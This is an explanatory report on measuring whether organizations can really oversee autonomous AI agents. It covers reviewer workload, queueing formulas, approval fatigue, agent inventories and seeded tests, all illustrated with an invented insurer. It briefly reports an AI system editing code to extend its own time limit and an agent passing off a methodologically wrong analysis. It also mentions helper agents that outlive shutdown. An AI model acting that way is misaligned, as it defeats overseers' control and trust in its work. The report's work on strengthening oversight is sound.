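# Measuring whether a deploying organization can actually oversee autonomous AI agents

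## What it takes to oversee an AI agent

Overseeing an AI agent means understanding what it does and exercising informed control over it. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. It plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and continues without needing instructions at each step. Organizations already use agents to process documents, deal with customers and write code, and people who worry about this usually ask for a human supervisor. But a company may have a written policy, a named person in charge and a stop button, and still have nobody who would notice that an agent had gone wrong. An assessor, such as an internal auditor or a regulator, can investigate whether the organization is actually able to supervise its agents.

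### Agents and the organizations that deploy them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents by their ability to work in a loop. A single prompt to a language model gets a single answer, whereas an agent can try something, get an error message back and try something else. Two layers of software around the model make this possible. The harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as new text, while the scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, memory and services. The harness can also include checkpoints where the agent must wait for a person's approval. When Reid and colleagues say that an agent plans, they mean that the model produces outputs we would associate with planning if they came from a person.

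The deployer is the organization that uses an agent in its own operations, whether or not it built the model. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act similarly defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", excluding personal use. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An organization that builds its own agents is both.

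A hypothetical insurer uses 60 AI agents to handle claims. Each agent reads a claim, asks the customer for missing documents, decides within set limits what to pay, and sends the payment. The insurer bought the model from an AI company, but the insurer is the deployer, and it has the claims files and experienced staff needed to judge whether a payment was right.

Suppose the invented insurer had instead bought an older system that gives each claim a fraud score. A claims handler would read the score, compare it with the file and decide. A bad score would do no harm until a person acted on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the overseer's job has grown since such systems. A score is a single output to check. A chatbot's long answer may have no single correct version to check it against. An agent takes intermediate actions faster than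 anyone can review them, and some of them delete a file or move money before anyone has checked them. Testing before deployment is not enough, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take, so some of the judging has to happen while the agent runs.

People are not well suited to this work. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated approval prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. They also revive the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that operators of industrial automation lose their skills as the machine does more, so they are least ready to step in when it fails. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from coding tools, chatbots and older automation. It gives good reason to expect the same decline among people who review insurance claims, but does not prove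 it.

Timing matters as much as attention. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a person "in the loop" provides no meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the consequential change. If the invented insurer's money leaves at noon, a reviewer who opens the payments list at five o'clock can record the payments but can't stop them.

### Demand, capacity and the gap

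*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between having the means of oversight and actually overseeing, which are easy to confuse. The paper makes this distinction for AI companies that automate their own research. Applying it to an insurer or a hospital extends that work, but the definitions don't depend on the subject being research.

- **Oversight demand** is how much oversight a set of agents needs, given what they can do and how often they act.
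- **Oversight capacity** is the expertise, staff time, tools and authority that an organization has available for oversight. (Authority is an addition to the original list. An expert who may not stop an agent adds little.)
- **Achieved oversight** is the understanding and control that people actually exercise.
- **The oversight gap** is demand minus achieved oversight.

Capacity does not appear in that subtraction. It limits how much oversight an organization can achieve, but Chan and colleagues stress that cost or negligence may lead an organization to forgo oversight it could perform. The invented insurer might employ skilled reviewers, give them a good dashboard and set aside hours for checking claims. If their manager then rates them on claims closed per day, they will learn to approve claims without opening the files. An assessor who counted reviewers, hours and licences would not detect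 this problem.

The two quantities therefore need different measurements. To measure capacity, Chan and colleagues propose a controlled experiment in which an AI system is instructed to sabotage the work in a copy of the real environment. The result is the share of its attempts that the organization's oversight catches. They add that the experiment does not quite measure the oversight achieved in ordinary work. For that, they propose checking a random sample of real outputs and recording whether anyone reviewed each one, what defects it had, how serious they were and when they were found. A rising share of defective outputs suggests a widening gap. This second measure misses defects that nobody finds, and an organization with poor oversight finds fewer defects.

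There is also no common unit for the subtraction. Because organizations differ in how they trade safety against speed and cost, Chan and colleagues track changes in the demand for oversight rather than say how much is enough in absolute terms. An assessor can often do the same. If the invented insurer doubles the number of claims its agents handle and its reviewers do no more than before, the gap has probably widened, whatever its original size.

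Automation can also narrow the gap. More capable agents may make fewer mistakes, which lowers the demand for oversight. Agents may take over routine work, freeing staff to review. Deployers can monitor software continuously, which few employees would accept for themselves. Which effect dominates at a particular deployer has to be measured.

### Four conditions, and a laboratory where one was missing

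What would an overseer need in order to turn capacity into real control? Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, start from the observation that a user hands an agent a goal, the agent turns the goal into a plan, and the plan becomes actions. Things can go wrong at each translation. They name four conditions for catching such failures. (Passi is also one of the three authors of the position paper on approval fatigue, so the two works are not independent.)

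- **Knowledge**: the overseer has a realistic picture of what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what the available controls do.
- **Observation**: the overseer can see and interpret the agent's steps, assumptions and use of tools as well as its final output.
- **Control**: the overseer can direct the work, for instance by limiting the agent's tools and data, requiring confirmation for some actions and forbidding others.
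- **Timely intervention**: the overseer can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the agent before errors compound.

Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. Someone with a pause button has to be able to tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is much easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has been doing.

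An overseer can also have less control than it seems to, because a limit does little if the agent can rewrite it. When the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research, it set a time limit on experiments. Some experiments ran over, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have tried to make the experiments faster.

The clearest case in the primer comes from a computational biology laboratory, where researchers were testing whether agents could do ordinary lab tasks in a way that scientists would accept. In one task, the agent had to compare fruit flies' movement with a small LED on and with it off, using tracking software's estimates of each fly's forward speed in every video frame. The lab's accepted method is to compute the averages for each fly and then average across the flies.

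The agent produced a tidy file with numbers within the team's tolerance, so it passed on the output alone. The team then reviewed the agent's steps and found that it had skipped the averages for individual flies and used one fly, with a heavily labelled track, to represent the whole group. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the numbers were right only because that fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

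If the team had stopped at the output file, the missing condition would have been observation. The scientists knew the correct method and had full power to reject the result, but the file would have given them no reason to use either. Similarly, an agent at the invented insurer might pay the right amount for a burst pipe because it copied the figure from a neighbour's claim. A reviewer who checks only the amount will approve it, and the agent may pay a badly wrong amount on the next claim it handles that way.

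The lead researcher described a second problem that is harder to spot, even with the agent's work on the screen. The task was to label when a fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging forward. Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB at one, so if an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label shifts by one video frame. The code still runs without errors and the plot looks plausible. An overseer who can see the steps also has to know that this kind of work can go wrong here.

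These examples come from one laboratory and use test tasks chosen by people who knew what a correct method looked like. They show how a correct output can hide a faulty procedure, but not how often this happens, which matters a great deal to a deployer.

### Before, during and after

An overseer can act at three moments. The first is before the agent starts, and Passi and Singh call this work *steering*. It consists of guidance about the task and configuration, which sets the folders and services the agent may use, how much computing time it may use, and which actions need approval. At the invented insurer, configuration includes a limit on what an agent may pay without approval, and guidance includes an instruction on how to treat storm damage.

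Steering takes little effort when it prevents a known failure, but someone has to foresee the failure. The biology lab argued over how much of the method to write into the agent's instructions. The agent filled in whatever the scientists left out, sometimes wrongly, but if they wrote too much, they had already done a good part of the work themselves. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions and cost more to run with full ones.

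In *real-time monitoring*, reviewers (people who approve, reject or check an agent's actions) or monitors (software that watches agents and raises alerts) follow the agent while it works. A scrolling log of everything the agent does is easy to provide but of little use to a person who has seconds to decide. Passi and Singh recommend showing the few cues that reveal a failure while there is still time to act. Their example is a plot that the lead researcher in the biology lab used as a quick check. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line on the plot should rise as the other falls. If it does not, something earlier in the analysis is wrong. The invented insurer might compare money paid per hour with claims received per hour. This would show some faults early but not explain them.

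People also monitor agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models and with its coding agent, Claude Code. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approved fewer individual steps and interrupted more often. An assessor could judge the same users careless from their approvals or attentive from their interruptions, and neither count shows whether they interrupted when it mattered.

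*Post-hoc auditing* means reconstructing what an agent did after it has finished. It caught the substituted fly, but it cannot reverse a payment that has already gone out, and it takes a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words. Asking the agent to explain itself instead is unreliable, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

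Chan and colleagues are more hopeful about records because AI systems leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than the same work done by a person. I think both points hold because they concern different quantities. A complete log adds to capacity, but it adds to achieved oversight only after somebody reads and understands it.

Some failures don't show up in any single case, however carefully someone reads the log, so someone must have the job of looking at results across cases. A reviewer at the invented insurer could find every payment defensible and miss that the agents pay customers in one district less than customers in another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look at results over days or weeks and may retrain the system or redesign the task.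 It adds a compliance layer, in which staff enforce legal and contractual duties.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The evidence a deployer gives an assessor about any of this will vary widely in quality. Financial auditors have long dealt with the same problem. *AS 2201*, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), ranks tests of a control, meaning a procedure or mechanism that should prevent, detect or correct a failure. Asking people produces the least evidence and is never enough on its own. Watching the work produces more, inspecting documents more still, and performing the control again oneself the most.

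We can adapt that order to AI agents as five kinds of evidence: a claim, a document, a record that a procedure ran, a test under realistic conditions, and outcomes. A stop button is a good example because it looks simple. Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those inside products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

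Suppose the invented insurer has a button that should halt all 60 agents.

| Evidence | What the assessor gets | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The head of claims says that staff can stop any agent at once | A responsible person believes this and has said so | Whether it is true |
| Document | A procedure names who may press the button and which systems it cuts off | Someone has thought the matter through, and an assessor can look for holes in the design | Whether the button works and whether staff know the procedure |
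| Record that a procedure ran | Logs of quarterly drills show all 60 agents changing to "stopped" | The button worked on those dates, as far as the log shows | Whether payments already in the queue still went out, and whether anyone would press it without a prompt |
| Test under realistic conditions | On a busy afternoon, the assessor introduces a faulty agent that makes dummy payments, and times how long they continue | Staff noticed this fault, had the authority to act, and stopped the payments in the measured time | Other faults, other shifts and later versions of the agents |
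| Outcomes | Records of real incidents show when the harm began, when someone pressed the button and what was lost | How the button and the people performed when it counted | Incidents that nobody noticed, and how much was luck |

Documents are useful even though they rank low. *When Agents Act Unwatched* makes this point about public documentation, which can show whether the necessary conditions exist but not whether people understand or use a control. If the insurer's diagram shows that the button cuts off the agents but leaves the payment queue running, the assessor has found a fault without testing anything. Auditors call this a question of design effectiveness, as distinct from operating effectiveness, which is whether people carried out the control over a period.

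A drill begins when somebody gives the order to press the button, so it covers only the last of the four conditions, intervention, and only the easiest part of that. The realistic test is a seeded test, which begins with an unannounced fault, a known-bad case placed in the normal flow of work. Staff pass only if they recognize the fault, can see it in time and have the power to act.

Outcomes come last in the order because they concern the harm itself. Gaube and colleagues include outcomes in their definition of human oversight, judging its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. But an absence of incidents is weak evidence that oversight works. Suppose that a fault serious enough to need the stop button strikes the insurer at random, on average once every two years (another invented figure). The chance of a year with no such fault is then *e*^(−0.5), or about 61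 percent. In most years, the insurer could therefore report a clean record even if the button didn't work. Similarly, the PCAOB holds that a material weakness in a company's controls may exist even when its accounts contain no material misstatement.

The PCAOB notes that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than to conclude that it does. For the invented insurer, one realistic test in which the payments kept flowing would be enough to show that its control does not work, at least until it made repairs. A pass would show only that the control handled one fault on one occasion. The standard gives more weight to tests that span a longer period and to tests close to the date of the assessment. Recency is especially important for agents because a vendor can replace the underlying model overnight, and an earlier pass is then evidence about agents that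 the insurer no longer runs.

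## How much oversight the agents need, and whether there are enough people

To measure how much oversight the agents need, an assessor first needs a list of them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) advises companies that supply agents to begin with an exhaustive inventory of each agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. They argue that most agents share much the same internal design, so the law that applies depends on the field an agent works in, what it does there and whose rights it affects. A deployer's need for the inventory is more basic, because it can't assign staff to review actions it doesn't know about.

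### The inventory

At the invented insurer, the entry for one agent might name the manager of household claims as its owner. The agent may read claim files, write to customers and pay up to €1,000 without approval. It has its own login, connects to the claims database, email and the payment system, and takes about 25 actions an hour. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes that organizations also record, for each deployment, the points where a person must approve, the test results that justified the release and the changes that require a new authorization. Chan and colleagues consider lists of AI permissions among the easiest oversight measurements for an AI company to start with.

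Reid and colleagues describe agents that act through a shared account, so the log records which account made a payment but not which agent made it or on whose behalf. They recommend giving every running copy of an agent a permanent identity tied to a named owner.

An assessor who reviews each agent's permissions separately can miss what the agents can do together. Suppose the insurer has an agent that isn't allowed to make payments but can pass requests to one that is. If the second agent treats every request as a valid instruction, the first can in effect pay customers. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. Under the World Economic Forum's rule, an agent acting for another should have only the permissions that both hold. An assessor can test for this problem by having the first agent request a dummy payment from the second.

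Some agents won't be in the inventory. Employees can now build agents with tools that require little or no programming, and the useful ones spread between teams. The World Economic Forum proposes formal governance for such an agent once it interacts with company systems, works across teams or does something consequential. To find these agents, the assessor needs records that other people keep for other purposes. At the insurer, the payment system lists every account that has paid a customer, the finance department has the bills from AI companies, and network logs show which machines contact those companies. If 63 software accounts made payments last month and the inventory has 60 agents, the assessor has to explain the other three accounts.

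The comparison should also run the other way, because a retired agent may still have a working login. Reid and colleagues add that an agent may start helper agents that keep running after it is shut down. An agent that an employee runs under their own name is the hardest to find, since its actions look like the employee's. If an account keeps taking 25 actions an hour through lunch, the organization should ask why.

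### Which actions need a person

The insurer's 60 agents take 12,000 actions in an eight-hour day. If each review takes four minutes, approving every action would occupy 100 people full time.

Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and send high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence ones to people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working version for a coding agent. The agent can read and search files without asking. It can also edit files inside the project, even important ones, because version control keeps the earlier copies. Most other actions, including web requests and operating system commands, go to a second AI model that can block them. Much of this division depends on whether an action can be reversed.

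The insurer might sort its agents' actions like this (all the figures are invented):

| Action | Impact | Can the insurer undo it? | Oversight | Number a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a claim file, write an internal note | Low | Yes | Later sampling | 8,400 |
| Ask a customer for a document, pay up to €1,000 to an account already on file | Moderate | Partly | Live watching by a monitor, and later sampling | 3,000 |
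| Pay more than €1,000, refuse a claim, change a customer's bank details | High | Often not | Approval beforehand | 540 |
| Anything the agents have rarely done before | Unknown | Unknown | Approval beforehand | 60 |

The third column should be based on tests of what the insurer can actually reverse. The table sorts actions rather than agents because one agent may do very different things within minutes. *SARC* (2026), which proposes building limits into the software around agents, gives the example of a customer-service agent that handles a harmless question and a credit decision in the same conversation.

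*SARC* also prefers rules that software can apply exactly, based on the action itself. In its worked example, a person must approve any purchase order of €50,000 or more. The software checks only which tool the agent is calling and the amount, not the agent's own description of the order.

Exact rules still leave gaps. An agent can stay under the insurer's limit by splitting a €1,800 payment in two, so the limit should apply to the total paid on a claim. Novelty is harder to write a rule for, because payment records don't mark which actions are unusual. The insurer could require approval for the first hundred times agents take each kind of action on each kind of claim. The number is arbitrary, but an assessor can check whether the insurer keeps to it.

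Sampling takes people too. Suppose the insurer checks 1 percent of the 11,400 actions that go ahead without approval each day. At four minutes each, that is 7.6 hours of work, or nearly one more full-time reviewer.

### The reviewers' load

Approvals alone come to 600 a day (5 percent of all actions), or 75 an hour. One reviewer can finish 15 an hour, so the load is five, enough to keep five reviewers busy without a pause. The insurer has six reviewers, who can finish 90 an hour between them, so their utilization (the share of their time spent on reviews) is 75/90, or 83 percent.

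An 83 percent workload means that each reviewer examines cases for 50 minutes of every hour, all day. The other ten minutes have to cover breaks, meetings, questions from colleagues and any other work. If these fill the ten minutes, or if one reviewer is sick, the insurer has no spare capacity. An assessor should therefore count the hours people spend on reviews rather than the number of people on the rota.

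*Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of an organization that uses AI for first drafts, likewise defines capacity as reviewers' attention rather than headcount. In the model, a draft takes almost no human time to produce, but a person has to check it, and an error the reviewer misses may require rework later. If one in ten of the insurer's cases returned for a second review, the reviewers would face 82.5 cases an hour instead of 75.

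The rule for sending cases to review has an even larger effect. If the insurer sent 6 percent of actions to people instead of 5, the reviewers would get 90 an hour, the most they can handle. Someone who tightens the rule to improve safety may not realize that the change requires another reviewer.

### How long cases wait

Reviewers with time to spare can still have a queue, because cases don't arrive at even intervals. Erlang C, a formula that call centers use for staffing, estimates how long the queue will be. *SARC* applies it to cases that agents refer to people.

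Call the load *a* (here 5) and the number of reviewers *c* (here 6). The formula compares the situations in which at least one reviewer is free with those in which all are busy. Each gets a weight in proportion to how often it occurs:

- some reviewer is free: *F* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c*−1)/(*c*−1)! = 91.4
- all reviewers are busy: *B* = (*a*^*c*/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*) = 130.2

The chance that a new case has to wait is *B*/(*F* + *B*) = 130.2/221.6, or about 59 percent. Dividing that chance by the spare capacity of 90 − 75 = 15 cases an hour gives a mean wait of 0.039 hours, or about 2.4 minutes. This mean includes cases that don't wait at all, so it is lower than the four-minute average for cases that do.

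A wait of 2.4 minutes would not be a problem. The table shows what happens as the volume rises while the six reviewers keep working at the same pace.

| Cases an hour | Utilization | Share that wait | Mean wait | Share still waiting after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 83% | 59% | 2.4 minutes | 5% |
| 82.5 (10% more) | 92% | 78% | 6.2 minutes | 22% |
| 86.25 (15% more) | 96% | 89% | 14.2 minutes | 47% |
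| 90 (20% more) | 100% | No stable value | No stable value | No stable value |

With 20 percent more volume, cases arrive on average exactly as fast as reviewers can finish them. The queue still grows without limit, because reviewers who run out of work for a few minutes can't use that time when cases later arrive in a rush. The growth isn't steady. If the insurer began with an empty queue and carried unfinished cases over each night, about 30 cases would be waiting on average after one day and about 60 after four. With 30 percent more volume, the queue would grow steadily by about 60 cases a day.

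At 90 cases an hour, a seventh reviewer would bring the mean wait back to 2.5 minutes. Shortening reviews slightly, to three minutes and 20 seconds each, would do the same by returning six reviewers to 83 percent utilization, though they might miss more.

Larger teams need proportionally fewer spare people. *Forecasting time series of inhomogeneous Poisson processes* (2008), which analyzes calls to a US bank, gives a rule of thumb that the spare staff needed above the minimum grows with the square root of that minimum. If the insurer quadrupled its volume, the minimum would rise from five reviewers to 20 and the spare staff from one to two, and a similar share of cases would wait. But a further 10 percent rise in volume would use up all the larger team's capacity, whereas the smaller team could absorb a rise of almost 20 percent.

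The formula has assumptions that an assessor should compare with the insurer's logs:

- Cases arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate (a Poisson process).
- Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones.
- Any reviewer can take any case, and cases go in order of arrival.
- No case leaves the queue before a reviewer reaches it.
- An agent sets a waiting claim aside and goes on to the next.

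If each agent stopped work until someone approved its request, the queue could never exceed 60 cases. The shortage would show up as idle agents and late payments instead.

The first assumption is the weakest. *Workload forecasting for a call center* (2010) reviews studies which found that calls don't follow the Poisson pattern even in ordinary call centers. The insurer's agents all run on one model and handle claims from the same weather, so their requests are likely to bunch. The formula's 2.4 minutes doesn't account for such surges. If a storm doubled the volume for an hour, 150 cases would arrive and reviewers would finish 90. Once volume returned to normal, reviewers would have time for 15 extra cases an hour, so clearing the other 60 would take four hours.

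Under *SARC*, human review of an action is too slow to count as oversight if the mean wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action without added cost. *SARC* also requires the system to refuse the action when nobody answers in time. In its purchase-order example, the limit is ten minutes. With that limit, the insurer's system would refuse about 5 percent of cases at normal volume, or 29 a day, before anyone had opened them. With 10 percent more volume, it would refuse more than a fifth. (The true numbers would be somewhat lower, since each refusal shortens the queue.) This is safer than letting unread payments go out, but some customers with valid claims would be refused.

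### How many agents one person can supervise

Research on robots offers a quicker estimate. Fan-out is the number of similar machines that one person can operate at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on commanding robot swarms, gives a formula that goes back to Olsen and Goodrich in 2003:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator takes to deal with the robot. One paper cites earlier work in which an operator could command eight to twelve robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of extra robots leveled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood thought this number depended heavily on the task.

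*FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, still uses the method to choose how many drones to give each pilot in its study. In preliminary tests, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Changing a drone's route took about 51 seconds, taking manual control took 38 seconds, and launching a drone after charging took 5 seconds. Those times imply roughly ten drones per pilot.

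Each of the insurer's agents needs a review every 48 minutes on average, and each review takes four minutes. That gives a fan-out of 12 agents per reviewer, so 60 agents would need five reviewers. But with five reviewers, the load equals the capacity and the queue never reaches a stable length. Fan-out assumes that agents need attention one at a time, whereas Erlang C allows for several needing it at once. A deployer should therefore treat fan-out as an upper limit and assign each reviewer fewer agents.

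For language-model agents, even this upper limit is doubtful because neglect time is hard to measure. A drone that loses its GPS signal triggers a warning, but an agent that has misread a policy condition may keep producing claim decisions that look fine, so nobody knows that its neglect time has run out. Interaction time also varies, because the longer a reviewer leaves an agent alone, the more of its work they have to read before they can judge the next step.

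*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) explains part of the mismatch. Thomas Sheridan's classic framework for supervising machines mostly concerned automation that carried out people's goals or instructions, whereas coding agents decide much more about how to do a task. Developers in the study had to keep the agent's work in line with what they wanted, make sure it was good as well as finished, and maintain their own understanding of it. Fan-out at best measures how long these activities take, not whether the person succeeds at them.

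In a controlled study, 16 people tried *ParallelPilot* (2026), an interface for developers who run several coding agents at once. They completed more tasks, ran more agents at the same time (a higher "fan-out", in the terms of robot research) and spent less effort keeping track of them. But the study found no improvement in users' sense of control, and some participants felt less familiar with the code once the tool did the tracking for them. Sixteen people are too few to settle the matter, but employees may supervise more agents while understanding less of their work, so a deployer's count of agents per employee measures only workload.

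### What people do when an agent asks permission

All these calculations assume that a reviewer examines each case for four minutes. Most of the data on what people actually do comes from programming, where agents ask for permission before they run commands or change files.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission, 47.7 percent believed they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee said reading everything would defeat the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

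About 77 percent of the volunteers said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others, and 64 percent said the same of unexpected requests. This supports sorting actions by impact and novelty, since people seem willing to look closely at requests that stand out. But the volunteers were describing their own habits, and people tend to describe themselves as careful.

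Usage records avoid that problem but are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests, up from 93 percent in Anthropic's earlier post. Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because a careful person would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. The company points out that users reject 39 percent of its agent's plans, so they do object to some things. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, rather than because the plan is dangerous. Anthropic also published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check.

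The settings are stronger evidence, because people use them to remove the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for operating-system commands. Almost half have written their own rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of those rules cover any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do nearly anything. An inventory of an agent's official permissions would not include any of these settings.

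Experience has a similar effect. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* reports Anthropic's finding that, as its users gained experience, the share of sessions without any approvals rose from about 20 percent to more than 40 percent, and interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns to 9 percent. The study's text, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted under the same title, notes that the product asks for approval of every action by default. Part of the rise in sessions without approvals may therefore come from people choosing the settings they always wanted.

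*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request gave too little information to judge (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a program called "setup" looks routine but doesn't show what the program will do. Because the reports cover only cases that went wrong, they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

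Letting people set rules in advance has not solved the problem so far. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, participants' own rules stopped less overreach than approval of each action or automated review. Most participants set most of their rules to "ask", which left the decision until the agent was about to act, and people explicitly approved most of the overreach that got through.

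A programmer wants the agent to finish and loses time with every interruption, whereas a claims reviewer's job is to review. The percentages may therefore not apply to claims reviewers, and a deployer should measure its own. But the work could be similarly monotonous. If the insurer's reviewers approved 97 percent of cases, a reviewer who handled 100 a day would reject three.

### Limits on the reviewers' load

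Reid and colleagues propose that a deployer set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. They list six measures to track against that limit. Five come from ordinary records, but one, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, requires a seeded test.

| Measure | At the invented insurer | How to read a change |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age: how long cases have been waiting | 95% of reviews begin within 10 minutes | A rise means that cases are arriving faster than reviewers can take them, at least for a while |
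| Approvals per hour | About 12 for each reviewer | A reviewer well above 15 is spending less than four minutes on a case |
| Dwell time: how long a reviewer has a case open | 4 minutes | A fall may mean easier cases or less reading |
| Escalation rate: the share of actions that go to a person | 5% | At 6%, six reviewers have no spare capacity |
| Override rate: the share of proposed actions that reviewers reject or change | 3% | A fall may mean better agents or less attentive reviewers |

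No single row can show whether the insurer has enough reviewers. Suppose two of the six reviewers begin to skim, spending one minute on each case instead of four. The team can now finish 180 cases an hour, utilization falls to 42 percent and the queue almost disappears. A manager who looks only at queue age will conclude that the insurer has more reviewers than it needs. Because reviewers may skim, the four minutes in the calculation should not come from the logs, which record only how long reviewers actually take. The insurer could instead time experienced staff on a sample of cases, with no queue behind them and instructions to check everything.

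When the load exceeds the limit, Reid and colleagues require the system to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. If volume at the insurer rose by 20 percent, pausing ten of the 60 agents would bring it back to 75 cases an hour. That takes minutes, while a new reviewer may need weeks of training. Slowing all the agents is also quick, but some claims, such as one from a family whose house has flooded, can't wait. The World Economic Forum recommends measures that protect the quality of review as well as its speed, including rotating approvers and setting time limits for referred cases to match the agents' speed.

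Another, cheaper response, which appears on neither list, is to send fewer cases to people. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models AI systems that refer some tasks to human experts, shows why managers might be drawn to it. Each referral has a fixed labor cost and adds to a delay cost that rises faster as the queue grows, so letting borderline cases through can look sensible on a busy day. An assessor should find out who can change the insurer's referral rule, and then plot the escalation rate against the daily volume of claims. If the rate drops on the busiest days, the queue may be short because people are reviewing a smaller share of the agents' actions.

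## Whether reviewers and monitors catch mistakes

Reviewers can miss mistakes even when they have enough time for every case. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. An assessor can use seeded tests, which plant mistakes among the real cases, to measure how well reviewers catch them.

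### How a seeded test works

Suppose an assessor plants 60 bad cases in the review queue of the invented insurer. The first job is to choose the failures. Mistakes that the agents have really made are the best source, because people who invent faults may invent obvious ones. The 60 might include ten each of six kinds:

- a payment for damage that the policy excludes
- a duplicate payment
- a refusal of a valid claim
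- a payment to a bank account that someone changed the day before
- an amount copied from another customer's claim
- a decision based on last year's policy terms

Each case needs a right answer that doesn't come from the agent. Two experienced claims handlers could work it out separately before seeing the agent's proposal. The order matters because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. If the two handlers disagree, the assessor should drop the case.

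The planted cases should then arrive through the ordinary queue, at random times, on every shift and in the usual format. Sending six a day for ten days would add 1 percent to the reviewers' work. Sending all 60 in one day would add 10 percent and raise the average wait from 2.4 minutes to 6.2, so the assessor would be testing an overloaded team. Reviewers can know that tests happen, as long as they don't know which cases are tests.

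A planted case must not hurt anyone if a reviewer approves it. The insurer can use dummy customers and have the payment system discard any payment that carries a hidden test number. Someone who knows which cases are planted should be on call, in case a reviewer phones a dummy customer or reports a fraud to the police.

The assessor needs to write down the scoring rules beforehand. A reviewer catches a fault by rejecting or correcting the case for the right reason before the action would have taken effect. A reviewer who rejects a duplicate payment because the customer's name looks misspelled has stopped the payment but missed the fault. If the system refuses a case because nobody opened it within ten minutes, that doesn't count as a catch either.

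### What the score means

The insurer's reviewers catch 42 of the 60 cases, a detection rate of 70 percent. With so few cases, chance has a large effect on the result, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 58 to 80 percent. For a single reviewer who caught seven out of ten, the interval would run from 40 to 89 percent, so this test is too small to measure individual reviewers with the precision it gives for the team.

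A detection rate is also easy to raise by rejecting everything. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* therefore distinguishes four outcomes: a screener can stop a dangerous bag, let one through, stop a harmless bag or let it through. Suppose that 2 percent of the 600 actions the insurer's staff review each day are bad, and that reviewers reject or change 3 percent. An average day looks like this (all the figures are invented):

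| | Reviewer rejects or changes it | Reviewer approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action | 8.4 | 3.6 | 12 |
| Good action | 9.6 | 578.4 | 588 |
| Total | 18 | 582 | 600 |

- The **detection rate** is the share of bad actions that reviewers catch: 8.4/12, or 70 percent.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of good actions that they reject: 9.6/588, or 1.6 percent.
- **Precision** is the share of rejections that are correct: 8.4/18, or 47 percent.

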